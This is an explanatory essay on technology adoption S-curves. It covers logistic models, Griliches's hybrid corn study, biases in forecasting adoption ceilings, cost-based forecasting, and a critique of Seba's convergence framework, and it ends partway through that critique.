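# Technology S-curves and the timing of adoption: can a confluence of technologies suddenly change a specialised field?

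## The S-curve of adoption and its three parameters

A technology S-curve is a graph, over time, of the share (or sometimes the number) of potential users who have adopted a new technology. For most technologies that succeed, the line climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off, forming a stretched S. The video recorder is a typical case. It went on sale in the United States in 1965 and took about 19 years to reach a tenth of households. The next fifth of households bought one in about three years, and the fifth after that in two. Woo and Magee (2017) compiled these figures, and the same ones for 17 other products, in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*.

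Social scientists have studied such curves since the 1940s, and forecasters use them to estimate when a technology that few people own will become common. Some forecasters go further and argue that when several separately developed technologies become good or cheap enough at about the same time for people to use them together, adoption takes off suddenly, at a date that can be predicted. They call this coincidence a confluence, or convergence. The claim is especially interesting for a specialised field, meaning a small professional or research community with shared problems, tools and standards of success, because people who share that much might all switch within a few years of each other.

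We can check the claim that a field can change suddenly only if we have a way to measure "suddenly". The S-curve of adoption provides one through three parameters, which are the ceiling, the start date and the speed. The ceiling is the final level of adoption, which may be well short of everybody. The start date is when adoption reaches a stated low level, usually 10% of the ceiling. The speed is how fast adoption rises from there, usually reported as the number of years it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. The three can vary separately, so a forecaster can be right about the ceiling and still miss the start date by ten years.

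### Adoption and performance

Two different graphs are called S-curves, and popular accounts often merge them. The adoption curve plots users against time. The performance curve plots how well a technology works, or how little it costs, against time or engineering effort. In the 1980s the management consultant Richard Foster popularised the idea that performance also follows an S-curve, with slow progress while engineers learn the basics, quick progress after that, and a flattening as they near a physical limit. The management scholar Clayton Christensen examined the idea in the disk drive industry in 1992.

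People who confuse adoption with technical improvement can mistake a steep fall in cost for evidence that a technology is already selling, or a flattening sales chart for evidence that it has stopped improving. Woo and Magee examined the second inference. They measured performance as output per unit of price or of another constraint, such as volume. In the technologies they studied, performance grew by a roughly constant percentage each year. This rate held in the later part of the adoption curve, when growth in users was slowing because the market was filling up.

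They also found that products built on faster-improving technologies spread faster, and that the link was stronger early in the curve than later. The two curves are therefore connected, but one can't be used in place of the other. All 18 products had reached more than half of their potential users, so the sample can show that rapid improvement goes with rapid spread among successful technologies, but not that rapid improvement makes a technology succeed.

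### The logistic equation

Most studies describe the adoption curve with one equation, the logistic:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here P(t) is the share of users who have adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling. The midpoint t₀ is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k is the growth rate per year. The same curve has a second form, which shows where the shape comes from:

dP/dt = k · P · (1 − P/K)

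The left side is the gain in adoption per unit of time. The right side makes this gain proportional to the adoption already achieved (P) and to the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled (the bracket). At the beginning, the bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows almost exponentially. The number of users rises by about 35% a year with k = 0.3, and by a factor of almost 2.5 a year with k = 0.9. Near the ceiling, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to almost nothing. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where adoption gains k·K/4 a year, or 7.5 percentage points for k = 0.3 and a ceiling of 100%.

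The time from 10% to 90% follows from rearranging the equation. Divide the share that has adopted by the share that eventually will but hasn't yet, and take the natural logarithm:

ln(P / (K − P)) = k(t − t₀)

This turns the S into a straight line with slope k. The ratio inside the logarithm is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so the logarithm rises by ln 9 − ln(1/9) = ln 81, or about 4.4, between those points. It rises by k each year, so going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/k ≈ 4.4/k years. That is roughly 15 years for a growth rate of 0.3 and 5 years for 0.9. The ceiling cancels out, so by this measure a technology that ends up with a fifth of its field can spread just as fast as one that takes over entirely.

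The logistic curve approaches zero as one goes back in time but never reaches it, so a start date needs a convention such as the 10% mark, which falls 2.2/k years before the midpoint. The curve is also symmetric about its midpoint, but Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 historical growth records and found them systematically asymmetric.

### Why users don't all switch at once

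Economists and sociologists have two main explanations for why adoption of a better new technology can take decades and follow an S-curve.

In the contagion account, people adopt after contact with someone who already has. Its roots lie in a 1943 rural sociology study by Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, who interviewed Iowa farmers about switching to a new kind of corn seed. The sociologist Everett Rogers later built on such work to develop a general theory of how innovations spread. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, sums up the qualities of an innovation that Rogers thought mattered to a potential user: its advantage over the old way, its fit with existing habits and norms, its complexity, how easily one can try it, and how easily one can judge the result of a trial.

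The economist Edwin Mansfield supplied the mathematics in 1961, and David (2003) sets it out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. If people meet at random, the chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the share of users. If a constant fraction of those meetings produces a convert, the result is the logistic, with k depending on how persuasive the meetings are. The marketing scholar Frank Bass added a second influence in 1969. In his model, non-users adopt at a rate p + qF, where F is the share that has already adopted, p represents outside sources such as advertising, and q represents imitation. When p is zero, this is the logistic again. According to Hall, word of mouth plays a much bigger role than the media in estimates of the Bass model for consumer durables.

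In the threshold account, a technology becomes profitable for some users earlier than for others, so adoption can be gradual even without ignorance or imitation. David developed this idea in the 1960s from the case of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. A reaper cost the same whether a farmer had ten acres of wheat or a hundred, but the wages it saved grew with the acreage, so only farms above a break-even acreage, the threshold, had reason to buy one. In the American Midwest before the Civil War, the farms with more grain bought first. The rest followed as harvest wages rose relative to the cost of the machine and as the manufacturer, Cyrus McCormick, improved on the 1834 design.

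With a suitable spread of farm sizes, this too produces an exact logistic. Suppose the break-even size z* falls at a rate λ per year, and the odds that a farm is larger than z* are (z*/m)^(−γ), where m is the median farm size and γ is higher the more alike the farms are in size. The log-odds of adoption are then −γ · ln(z*/m). Since ln z* falls by λ every year, the log-odds rise by γλ every year, so adoption follows a logistic with k = γλ. If the threshold falls by about 10% a year and γ is 3, k is 0.3 and adoption takes 15 years. If the farms are more alike and γ is 9, the same fall in the threshold gives k = 0.9 and adoption takes 5 years.

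That last step matters for specialised fields. A community whose members do similar work with similar budgets has a high γ, so a gradual improvement in the technology can produce a rapid switch. The switch can also follow a long period in which almost nobody adopts, because the threshold is still out of reach for nearly everyone.

The economist Stephen Davies developed another version in 1979. As Woo and Magee summarise it, people's tastes follow a bell curve, and each person adopts once the product's usefulness passes a personal threshold. Geroski's *Models of technology diffusion* (2000) surveys both families of models and treats the contagion model as the most common explanation of the S-curve.

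We cannot tell from a good fit to the logistic which account is right, since both can generate the same curve, a point David also makes with several other models. The accounts differ in what would speed up adoption. If ignorance holds people back, demonstrations and publicity should help. If the technology isn't yet worth its cost to the people who lack it, only a cheaper or better product will help. Hall adds another reason for delay, compatible with both accounts. Users choose between adopting now and adopting later, and most of the cost comes at the start and can't be recovered, so it can be sensible to wait when the benefits are uncertain.

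### Hybrid corn

The classic attempt to explain the three parameters with data is about hybrid corn in the United States. Breeders had known since 1908 that crossing two weak inbred lines could produce plants that outyielded ordinary, wind-pollinated corn, but the seed was far too expensive. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station proposed crossing two of these hybrids, which made the seed practical to produce. In 1925 Henry A. Wallace, who founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed a year later, wrote in a farm paper that no such seed was yet for sale and that the revolution would come within 10 or 15 years. Hybrids made up 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940.

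Other states adopted hybrid corn at quite different times and rates, and Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a doctoral study at the University of Chicago, set out to explain why. He used the Department of Agriculture's yearly estimates of the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts within them. For each area he chose a ceiling by trial, plotting the data on special graph paper until the points fell on a straight line. He then fitted the line by least squares, using only the years when adoption was between 5% and 95% of the ceiling. This summarised each area's adoption history as a start date, a growth rate and a ceiling. Here are six of the state results, with the growth rate also converted into years.

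| State | Start date (10% of ceiling) | Growth rate k | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 0.79 | 5.6 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Georgia started twelve years after Iowa and five years after Tennessee, yet once under way it moved faster than Tennessee did.

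The curves fit extremely well, accounting for at least 89% of the variation in the transformed data in every state and usually for 98% or 99%. Griliches warned against reading too much into this, because the transformation gives less weight to misses in the middle of the curve and the fitting leaves out the extremes. The Department had also told its state statisticians, in effect, to adjust doubtful figures with a growth curve, which may have produced some of the S shape. After reading their correspondence, he concluded that the effect was small. In any case, the differences between states in date and speed are too large for smoothing to explain. He called the logistic a summary device, and decades later he described time in it as "essentially exogenous". The curve describes adoption over time but doesn't explain what causes it.

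He explained the start date by the supply of seed. A hybrid bred for Iowa does poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region. He called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". To check that the 10% mark was a sensible measure of the start date, he used published yield tests to find the year in which hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in each area. Ranking the areas by that year gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the year farmers reached 10% (a rank correlation of 0.93), which came about two years later. Southern farmers adopted late because they had no good hybrids to plant until the mid-1940s.

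He argued that regions got their seed in the order they did because companies went first where they expected the most profit, meaning where corn was densest. The evidence for this is the weakest in the study. When he put density into a regression with the other likely causes, no more than one of them ever showed a clear effect. He then grouped the districts by the year companies entered them and found a correlation of −0.82 between density and start date, or −0.94 without the Southeast, where state research came late and some authorities obstructed outside seed companies. However, averaging over groups tends to raise correlations. Seed company executives also told him that market size guided them, and hybrid corn, though invented on the East Coast, became a commercial success in the middle of the Corn Belt.

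Griliches attributed the speed of adoption to the farmers. Hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20% nearly everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest where yields were already high. The yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states, and roughly the same between districts. Griliches (1960) argued in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that a bigger gain is a stronger stimulus and takes less time to notice. Almost no farmer planted the whole corn crop with hybrids the first time, so noticing the gain took several seasons.

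The same two measures accounted for 71% of the variation in ceilings between states but only 39% between districts, even with a measure of farm capital added. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land, and their use in the region levelled off at about 30 to 60% of the acreage.

The ceiling proved the hardest of the three parameters to estimate. In 1957 Griliches put the ceiling for hybrid corn at 53% in Louisiana and 60% in Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later he expected the South to settle at 70 to 80%. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, reports that hybrids covered 96.3% of corn acreage nationwide by 1960. Ceilings estimated while a curve is still rising can evidently be too low.

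Adoption looks slower when measured over a larger area. Seven of the nine Illinois districts that Griliches fitted had growth rates of 0.91 or more, but the rate for the whole state was 0.79, because its southern districts started about four years behind the northern ones. The national curve runs from 0.1% of acreage in 1933 to 1960, while Iowa went from 10% to 90% in about four years. Quick local switches that start at different dates add up to a slow national one. For this reason alone, adoption in a single laboratory science should look more sudden than in, say, the world's car fleet.

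### The sociologists' objection, and some later ones

Griliches ended the study with the provocative view that, over the long run and across regions, "sociological" variables such as education or social standing tend to cancel out, leaving economic variables to determine the pattern. Rural sociologists disagreed in their own journal. As David recounts it, they argued that farmers' readiness to take up hybrids really depended on whether the new seed fitted existing practices and beliefs, and whether their social contacts brought persuasive news of it.

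Griliches replied that this was a "false dichotomy", because fit with existing practice affects how profitable a seed is, and social contacts affect how profitable it seems. David comments that this reply broadened profitability to include everything, and that each side then declared victory. His complaint has some merit, because if every obstacle to adoption counts as a reduction in profit, the claim that profit governs adoption can no longer turn out false.

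The original regressions use bushels and acres, though, so they don't depend on that move. Griliches also tried adding the government's index of rural living standards, which had no detectable effect on the speed of adoption. He conceded that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, since poor farmers and poor corn land went together in most of the country. His best counterexample was the western plains, where he attributed slow adoption to dry land rather than poverty.

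The two sides disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. The sociologists wanted to know which farmer in a township adopts first, and Griliches wanted to know why Iowa was ahead of Alabama. Griliches himself said that personality and status might well matter for the first question. Hall later concluded that both economic and sociological factors probably mattered, and that the economic ones explained the differences between states well.

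Economists raised a more awkward criticism. David points out that hybrid plants needed more fertiliser and water and better weed control to perform as promised, and that a farmer who switched completely needed cash for new seed after a bad harvest. Farms in the same county differed in all of these, so the seed could be profitable on one farm and lose money on the next. This is the threshold account again, and it allows that some farmers knew all about hybrids and were right to refuse them.

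Sutch goes further and disputes that hybrids had a clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. Hybrids yielded more in nearly every district and year of the Iowa field trials from 1926 to 1940, but higher yields did not necessarily mean higher profits. He attributes the early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture. Wallace, who had made the 1925 forecast, was by then Secretary of Agriculture and still had a financial interest in his seed company. Sutch attributes the later rush to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, when one hybrid did noticeably well, and then to better varieties. If he is right, the steepest part of the adoption curve was due partly to drought, and Wallace's forecast came true partly because he was in a position to promote hybrids. The argument concerns the first years in Iowa and leaves Griliches's account of the differences between Iowa and the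 South largely intact.

Sutch also calls hybrid seed, synthetic fertiliser and the petrol tractor a "necessary triad", since the seed reached its full potential only with the other two. This makes hybrid corn relevant to the question of confluence. One can call an adoption sudden when the rise from 10% to 90% takes far less time than the enabling technologies (those the new way of working requires) took to mature. Hybrid corn in Iowa easily meets this definition, with about four years of adoption after almost three decades of breeding. But a single technology also produces a late start and a fast rise when it slowly becomes worthwhile for a group of similar users, such as Iowa's farms, which were large, fertile and planted mostly for the market.

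When assessing a supposed confluence, it helps to ask which of the three parameters changed. The arrival of the last missing piece may affect only the start date. Pieces that improve together may lower the threshold faster, which raises the speed of adoption, or they may make the technology worth having for people who would otherwise never have wanted it, which raises the ceiling.

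## How far ahead an S-curve can be forecast

People usually forecast adoption by fitting a curve to the years of data they have and extending it. Early data give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate but hardly constrain the ceiling.

Suppose two new methods begin to spread among the same group of users, both along a logistic curve with k = 0.4. One has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its midpoint in year 10, while the other has a ceiling of 20% and reaches its midpoint in year 5.8.

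| Year | Adoption with a ceiling of 100% | Adoption with a ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% |

Nobody could tell these apart in year 2, yet by year 10 one method has three times as many users as the other. Far below the ceiling, the logistic is almost exactly an exponential:

P(t) ≈ K · e^(−k·t₀) · e^(kt)

Early data on an S-curve determine the growth rate k and the product K · e^(−k·t₀), which is roughly the level of adoption at year 0, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ separately. With k = 0.4, halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint 1.7 years earlier (ln 2 / k) gives almost the same early curve.

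The curves separate once the smaller one starts to bend, but noise in real data can hide the difference. Wagenvoort estimates that in historical adoption records, even a forecast with the right parameters would miss observations at the 5% stage by about 28% on average. The two curves above don't differ by that much until about year 4, when the smaller one is a third of the way to its ceiling.

### Why standard fits set the ceiling too low

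In 1997 the marketing scholars Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed that fits to partial data err in a consistent direction, so the errors are not just random scatter around the truth. Wagenvoort's thesis measures the size of this bias.

Wagenvoort generated 50 yearly observations from a logistic curve with a known ceiling, a growth rate of 0.3 and modest noise. He or she then cut the series off at a chosen stage and fitted a new curve to it, repeating this 10,000 times for each stage. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true one, and the median estimate of the midpoint was three years early. A forecast with those values follows the true curve to about 20% adoption and then flattens too soon. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve, though it faded earlier under some other assumptions about the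 noise and the curve's shape.

The most common fitting method, non-linear least squares, did worse because its estimates varied so widely. The median was 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it. Wagenvoort shows the downward bias by simulation rather than deriving it from the equation, so we should expect its size to vary with the kind of data. The bias may partly explain why Griliches's ceilings for hybrid corn in the South were too low, although the seed also kept improving.

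Wagenvoort's correction relies on the fitted growth rate and amount of noise, which come out nearly right in the simulations even when the ceiling doesn't. A forecaster first fits the real data in the usual way, then uses the fitted growth rate and noise to simulate many artificial curves with a known ceiling, cut off at many different stages. Fitting these curves gives the ratio of the fitted ceiling to the true one at each stage. The forecaster then estimates which stage the real data have reached by comparing their distance to the fitted midpoint with the same distance in the artificial series. Dividing the fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage gives the corrected ceiling. For example, if the matching artificial fits come out at 40% of their true ceilings, a fitted ceiling of 12% of users becomes 30%.

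The correction removed most of the bias in the simulations. With 5% of the curve visible, the median corrected ceiling was close to the true one, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 60% and 125% of it. When Wagenvoort doubled the noise, the median corrected ceiling at the earliest stages was only 30 to 80% of the true one. The solar power and electric car records to which the thesis applies the method have roughly four to five times the original noise. The method also requires the forecaster to know what kind of noise the data contain, which is rarely possible with 15 yearly observations.

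The thesis connects the bias to Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The connection is plausible for forecasts made by fitting a curve, but the bias can't explain the pessimism of people who never fitted one.

### A common shape

If most technologies follow a similar curve, forecasters can use records of completed adoptions to judge which ceilings and speeds are plausible for a technology that has barely begun to spread. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, tried this on the 120 records mentioned earlier. Most of the details below come from the thesis, which includes the paper as a chapter.

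The researchers began with 1,362 time series from academic databases, governments and industry. They dropped 404 series for having fewer than ten observations, 290 for not having reached 80% of their estimated ceiling, and 211 for having too little early data. Many of the rest described the same technology in different places, so they kept one series for each technology, which removed another 302. They removed 34 more after inspecting them, mostly because the data were erratic or showed no sign of levelling off, and one other because it closely tracked another series. The remaining 120 range from monasteries in the twelfth century to mobile phones.

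The curve that described them best overall is the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists developed to describe the growth of animals such as fish. It adds one parameter, β, to the logistic:

dP/dt = k · P · (1 − (P/K)^β)

With β = 1 this is the logistic. Across the 120 technologies a value near 2/3 worked best, which means growth slows earlier and takes longer to approach the ceiling. For k = 0.3, growth from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes about 9 years and from 50% to 90% about 10.5, whereas the logistic takes a little over 7 years for each.

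The asymmetry matters when estimating the ceiling from the level of adoption at which growth peaks. Growth peaks at 50% of the ceiling on the logistic curve, at about 46% on the Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β = 2/3, and at 37% on the Gompertz, another popular asymmetric curve. If growth peaks when a technology has 1,000 users, these three curves imply ceilings of about 2,000, 2,150 and 2,700 users.

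When the researchers rescaled all 120 records to the same ceiling, growth rate and timing, the records lay almost on top of one another, and the Bertalanffy-Richards curve accounted for 93% of the variation. They call this shape universal, but they fitted a separate ceiling, speed and date to each technology in hindsight, so the result leaves most of a forecaster's questions open. Speeds vary widely, and the slowest technology had a growth rate of about 0.04, which means nearly 150 years from 10% to 90%.

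Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues (2025), in *Technological progress at national level*, analysed 27 datasets of adoption within countries and found that the ordinary logistic, which is symmetric, describes them simply and robustly. This may be compatible with the asymmetry that Wagenvoort and colleagues found, because they preferred worldwide records where they had a choice, and a worldwide curve adds up countries that start at different dates. If the countries that start late also adopt slowly, the top of the combined curve will stretch out even when every national curve is symmetric.

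### How far off the forecasts were

To test the method, the researchers cut each record off at some stage, such as 5% of its eventual ceiling, forecast the rest, and compared the forecast with what happened. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a range of ceilings and growth rates that seem plausible, gives more weight to the ones that fit the data, and produces a range of forecasts with probabilities. Its starting assumption is that the most likely ceiling is 36 times the current level of adoption. Early data barely constrain the ceiling, so early forecasts depend heavily on this assumption.

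Wagenvoort and colleagues report that their central forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made at the 5% stage and decades ahead. The detailed results in the thesis show larger errors. The table shows the factor by which the median technology's forecast missed, in either direction, averaged over all later stages of adoption. The thesis gives these errors as logarithms, and I changed only the units.

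| Stage at which the forecast is made | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the ceiling | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gap between these figures and the headline seems to come from treating a logarithmic error of 1 as an error of 100%, when it is a factor of 2.7. Half of the technologies had larger errors than the table shows. An error of a factor of 2.5 would mean, for example, forecasting 20% adoption for a date when the true figure is 50%. With k = 0.3, a technology on the Bertalanffy-Richards curve takes about six years to go from 20% to 50%.

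The Gompertz curve had the smallest errors from the 10% stage onwards, but its forecasts were too low. Those made at the 5% stage were typically about half the true value, and its probability ranges were far too narrow. The researchers prefer the Bertalanffy-Richards curve because it has little bias at the early stages. Judging by the table, the choice of curve matters less than how far adoption has already progressed.

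The researchers also had to widen their own forecast ranges, because adoption exceeded the top of the range more often than it should have. This happened partly because the method underestimated growth rates by about a quarter when it had data only up to the 5% stage. That casts some doubt on the ceiling correction described above, which relies on accurate early estimates of growth, although it uses a different fitting method. They fitted the amount of widening to the same 120 technologies, and it barely changed when they left out any one of them. The ranges are very wide for technologies that are still growing almost exponentially. For solar power, the 90% range for 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

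### Successes and shocks

These results all describe technologies that succeeded. A technology that stalled at 3% of its expected market either counts as mature with a small ceiling or was left out because it never produced a usable curve. Every technology tested from the 5% stage went on to reach at least 80% of its ceiling, so it grew at least sixteenfold. An analyst looking at a technology with a few early users can't know whether it will grow that much.

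The researchers acknowledge the bias towards successes. They repeated the test on 154 technologies, including those they had removed by inspection, and the results hardly changed. But the added technologies had also passed the 80% filter, so the check tests the researchers' judgement about data quality and doesn't address the larger problem of bias towards successes. We would need records of technologies that looked promising at the same stage and then faded to know how often an early forecast fails, and few people keep collecting data on those.

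The same selection affects the trend in speed. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones within the 120 records, but a slow technology that appeared in 1990 would not have matured in time to be included, while a slow one from 1850 could have.

Outside events can slow a technology that is already growing quickly. Nuclear power grew by about 30% a year during its rapid expansion. Using data up to 1974, the method forecasts about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy from nuclear power in 2024. The actual figure was about 2,500, near the bottom of the forecast's 95% range. Wagenvoort attributes the difference to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the regulation that followed. The forecast from data up to 1984, when growth had already slowed, is reasonable. The method can therefore detect a slowdown after it has begun, but it can't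 predict one caused by events outside the data.

A forecast that sets a fixed ceiling on output can also fail because the market grows. Natural gas and hydropower had nearly level shares of the world's energy, but their output rose by about 2% a year with total demand and passed the forecast ceilings. Measuring adoption as a share of the market avoids this problem, and shares are usually available in a specialised field, where one can count the laboratories or papers that use a method.

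Some researchers conclude that forecasters should rely less on the fitted curve. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) reports that, in tests on past data, measures of a technology's growth phase gave better forecasts than the parameters of a fitted S-curve. Peak growth in the leading countries also gave a reliable upper limit for growth worldwide. Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that S-curves are regularities in data, not causes or universal laws, and that careless use of them can make a contested process look inevitable. The 1974 nuclear forecast illustrates this, since the curve up to then gave no sign of what would stop the growth.

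### Forecasting costs instead

The other common approach extrapolates the cost of a technology. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the number built so far doubled. Wright's law, as people now call it, has the form

C = C₁ · x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so w = 0.32 means a fall of 20% per doubling.

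Wright's law relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production, while a generalised version of Moore's law, originally an observation about computer chips, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The two laws make the same prediction if production grows exponentially. For example, if cumulative production grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, so a 20% fall in cost per doubling becomes a fall of about 8% a year. The predictions differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. Wright's law then requires a forecast of production, which is largely a forecast of adoption, so it can't provide an independent forecast of adoption.

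In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, two of the co-authors of the 120-technology paper, tested the time-based version on the cost histories of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a constant trend plus a random shock. Suppose for simplicity that the shocks are independent and have standard deviation s. A forecaster who estimates the trend from the last m years and projects it τ years ahead will make an error in log cost with variance

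s² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket represents the shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and τ²/m represents the error in the estimated trend. With s = 0.1 and 20 years of data, a one-standard-deviation error in forecast cost is a factor of about 1.5 after 10 years and 1.9 after 20. Farmer and Lafond's version also allows for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. When they made forecasts from past dates and compared them with later costs, the errors for different technologies and horizons fell onto nearly the same distribution after rescaling. A forecaster can therefore estimate the likely error of a cost forecast.

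Cost is easier to extrapolate than adoption because a cost that falls by a steady percentage each year is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster has to estimate only the slope, without the ceiling that an adoption curve requires, at least until the cost nears the price of the raw materials. Cost data are also available earlier, since a technology has a price before it has many users.

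In the threshold account of adoption, we could predict the start date from a technology's cost trend if we assume that we know the threshold, that users care mainly about cost, and that they already have everything else they need to use the technology. We can't check the last assumption using the cost curve of one component. On these assumptions, if a technology costs four times what a typical user would pay, and its cost falls by 10% a year, it will reach the threshold in about 13 years. At 8% a year it takes nearly 17, and at 12% about 11.

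### The missing start date

An adoption forecast needs some adoption data to fit. Even among 120 well-documented successes, only 68 technologies had the five observations the test required by the time they reached 5% of their ceiling. A forecaster at that stage would have had very little data on the other 52.

Averages over past technologies don't reliably predict when adoption of a new one will start. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that the lag before adoption fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Part of the fall may be another selection effect, because a technology from after 2000 can't yet have a lag of 50 years. Even if the whole fall is real, an average lag of 15 years is of little use for predicting whether a particular method will arrive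 in 3 years or 30. The methods in this section can estimate, within a factor of two or three, how adoption will continue once a few percent of users have switched, but they don't predict when those first users will switch.

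## The argument that converging technologies cause a sudden shift

Forecasters use the convergence argument to try to predict when adoption of a new technology will start. They list the components it needs, extend the trend in each one's cost or performance, and look for the year when all of them will be good and cheap enough.

### Combination before the forecasters

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, used "technological convergence" to describe how industries that made very different products came to rely on the same ways of shaping metal. The armoury at Harpers Ferry was hammering hot metal into shaped dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers took up the technique in 1856. The first bicycles in America and England came out of sewing-machine factories. Albert Pope built his first one in a corner of a plant in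 Hartford, Connecticut, in 1878. When demand for bicycles fell, some makers moved on to cars.

Rosenberg uses "convergence" to mean one technique serving many products, whereas the forecasters mean several techniques combined in one product. The two are connected because a technique that engineers perfected for guns or bicycles is ready and cheap when carmakers need it. Bresnahan's *Technological Change in ICT* (2019) applies the same analysis to computing, emphasising the pool of knowledge that builds up in a competitive industry that supplies many others.

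In *Japan's Unique Capability to Innovate*, Fumio Kodama (1992) calls the combination of technologies within a single product "technology fusion". His main example is "mechatronics", a word coined in Japan in 1975 for machines that combine mechanics with electronics. The share of computer-controlled models in Japanese machine tool production jumped that year and kept rising quickly. Kodama says that in fusion "one plus one make more than two", because the combined product opens a market that neither industry had before.

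The evidence for this is suggestive. Japan's output of industrial robots, 80% of them computer-controlled, grew more than tenfold between 1977 and 1983, and output of the types of machine with at least 30% computer control generally grew faster than that of the others. But output of food-processing machinery, with only 3% computer control, grew by 71%, while output of sewing machines, with 20%, didn't grow. The data also cover only nine types of machine, which is too few to show whether fusion caused the growth or whether makers of fast-selling machines could better afford the electronics.

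In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that inventors build every new technology out of existing ones, and that each new technology then becomes a possible component of later ones. If he is right, convergence alone can't explain why a product spread suddenly, because technologies that spread slowly also combine earlier ones. The explanation has to involve the timing of the pieces or the way their costs combine.

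### Seba's framework

Tony Seba, an entrepreneur who has taught business courses at Stanford, turned the idea into an explicit forecasting method. He used it to argue that conventional cars and most of the energy industry would be obsolete by 2030. In an energy report for RethinkX, a think tank Seba co-founded, Dorr and Seba (2020) write that their method focuses on the market forces triggered by convergence, new business models, new products and exponential improvement.

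Seba (2014), in *The Seba Technology Disruption Framework*, describes convergence as several technologies, each improving at its own rate, reaching a point where new products become possible. His main example is the smartphone. He argues that Apple and Google launched the iPhone and Android within months of each other because bandwidth, digital imaging, touchscreens, computing, data storage, the cloud, lithium-ion batteries and sensors were all ready around 2007. A forecaster should be able to anticipate such a date by plotting each technology's performance per dollar.

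The example is weaker than it looks. The shorter account in RethinkX's *Disruption & The Great Transformation* lists only five technologies, leaving out the cloud, data storage and digital imaging. Neither list gives a threshold for each technology, such as how good a touchscreen had to be and the year it reached that level. Without thresholds, anyone can list the technologies in a successful product afterwards and say they were all ready when it appeared.

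The smartphone is also an example in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by a committee advising the American defence and intelligence agencies. The committee agreed with Seba that the most disruptive effects often come from combining technologies that people already understand well. Seba thinks such disruption can be dated, but the committee concluded that it is harder to foresee, because the technologies may have been around for years and give no obvious early signal. It thought forecasting was useful for reducing surprise rather than for making accurate predictions.

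### The five premises

Seba and RethinkX don't number their premises, but the argument needs five. Each of them faces a main objection.

1. The cost of each piece falls at a rate that forecasters can project. Seba gives 11.4% a year for solar panels since 1970, 41% for computing and 59% for digital imaging. (The solar figure is a fall in price, while the other two are rises in performance per dollar. A 41% rise is equivalent to a 29% fall in price.) The objection is that the rates change, and Seba himself provides examples. Improvement in lithium-ion batteries sped up from 14% to about 20% a year after 2010, while the petrol engine has barely improved in decades. He also accepts that solar costs depend on the volume shipped rather than on time, so dating them requires a sales forecast, as with Wright's law. The premise survives in a weaker form, because forecasters can estimate how far off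 a cost projection is likely to be.

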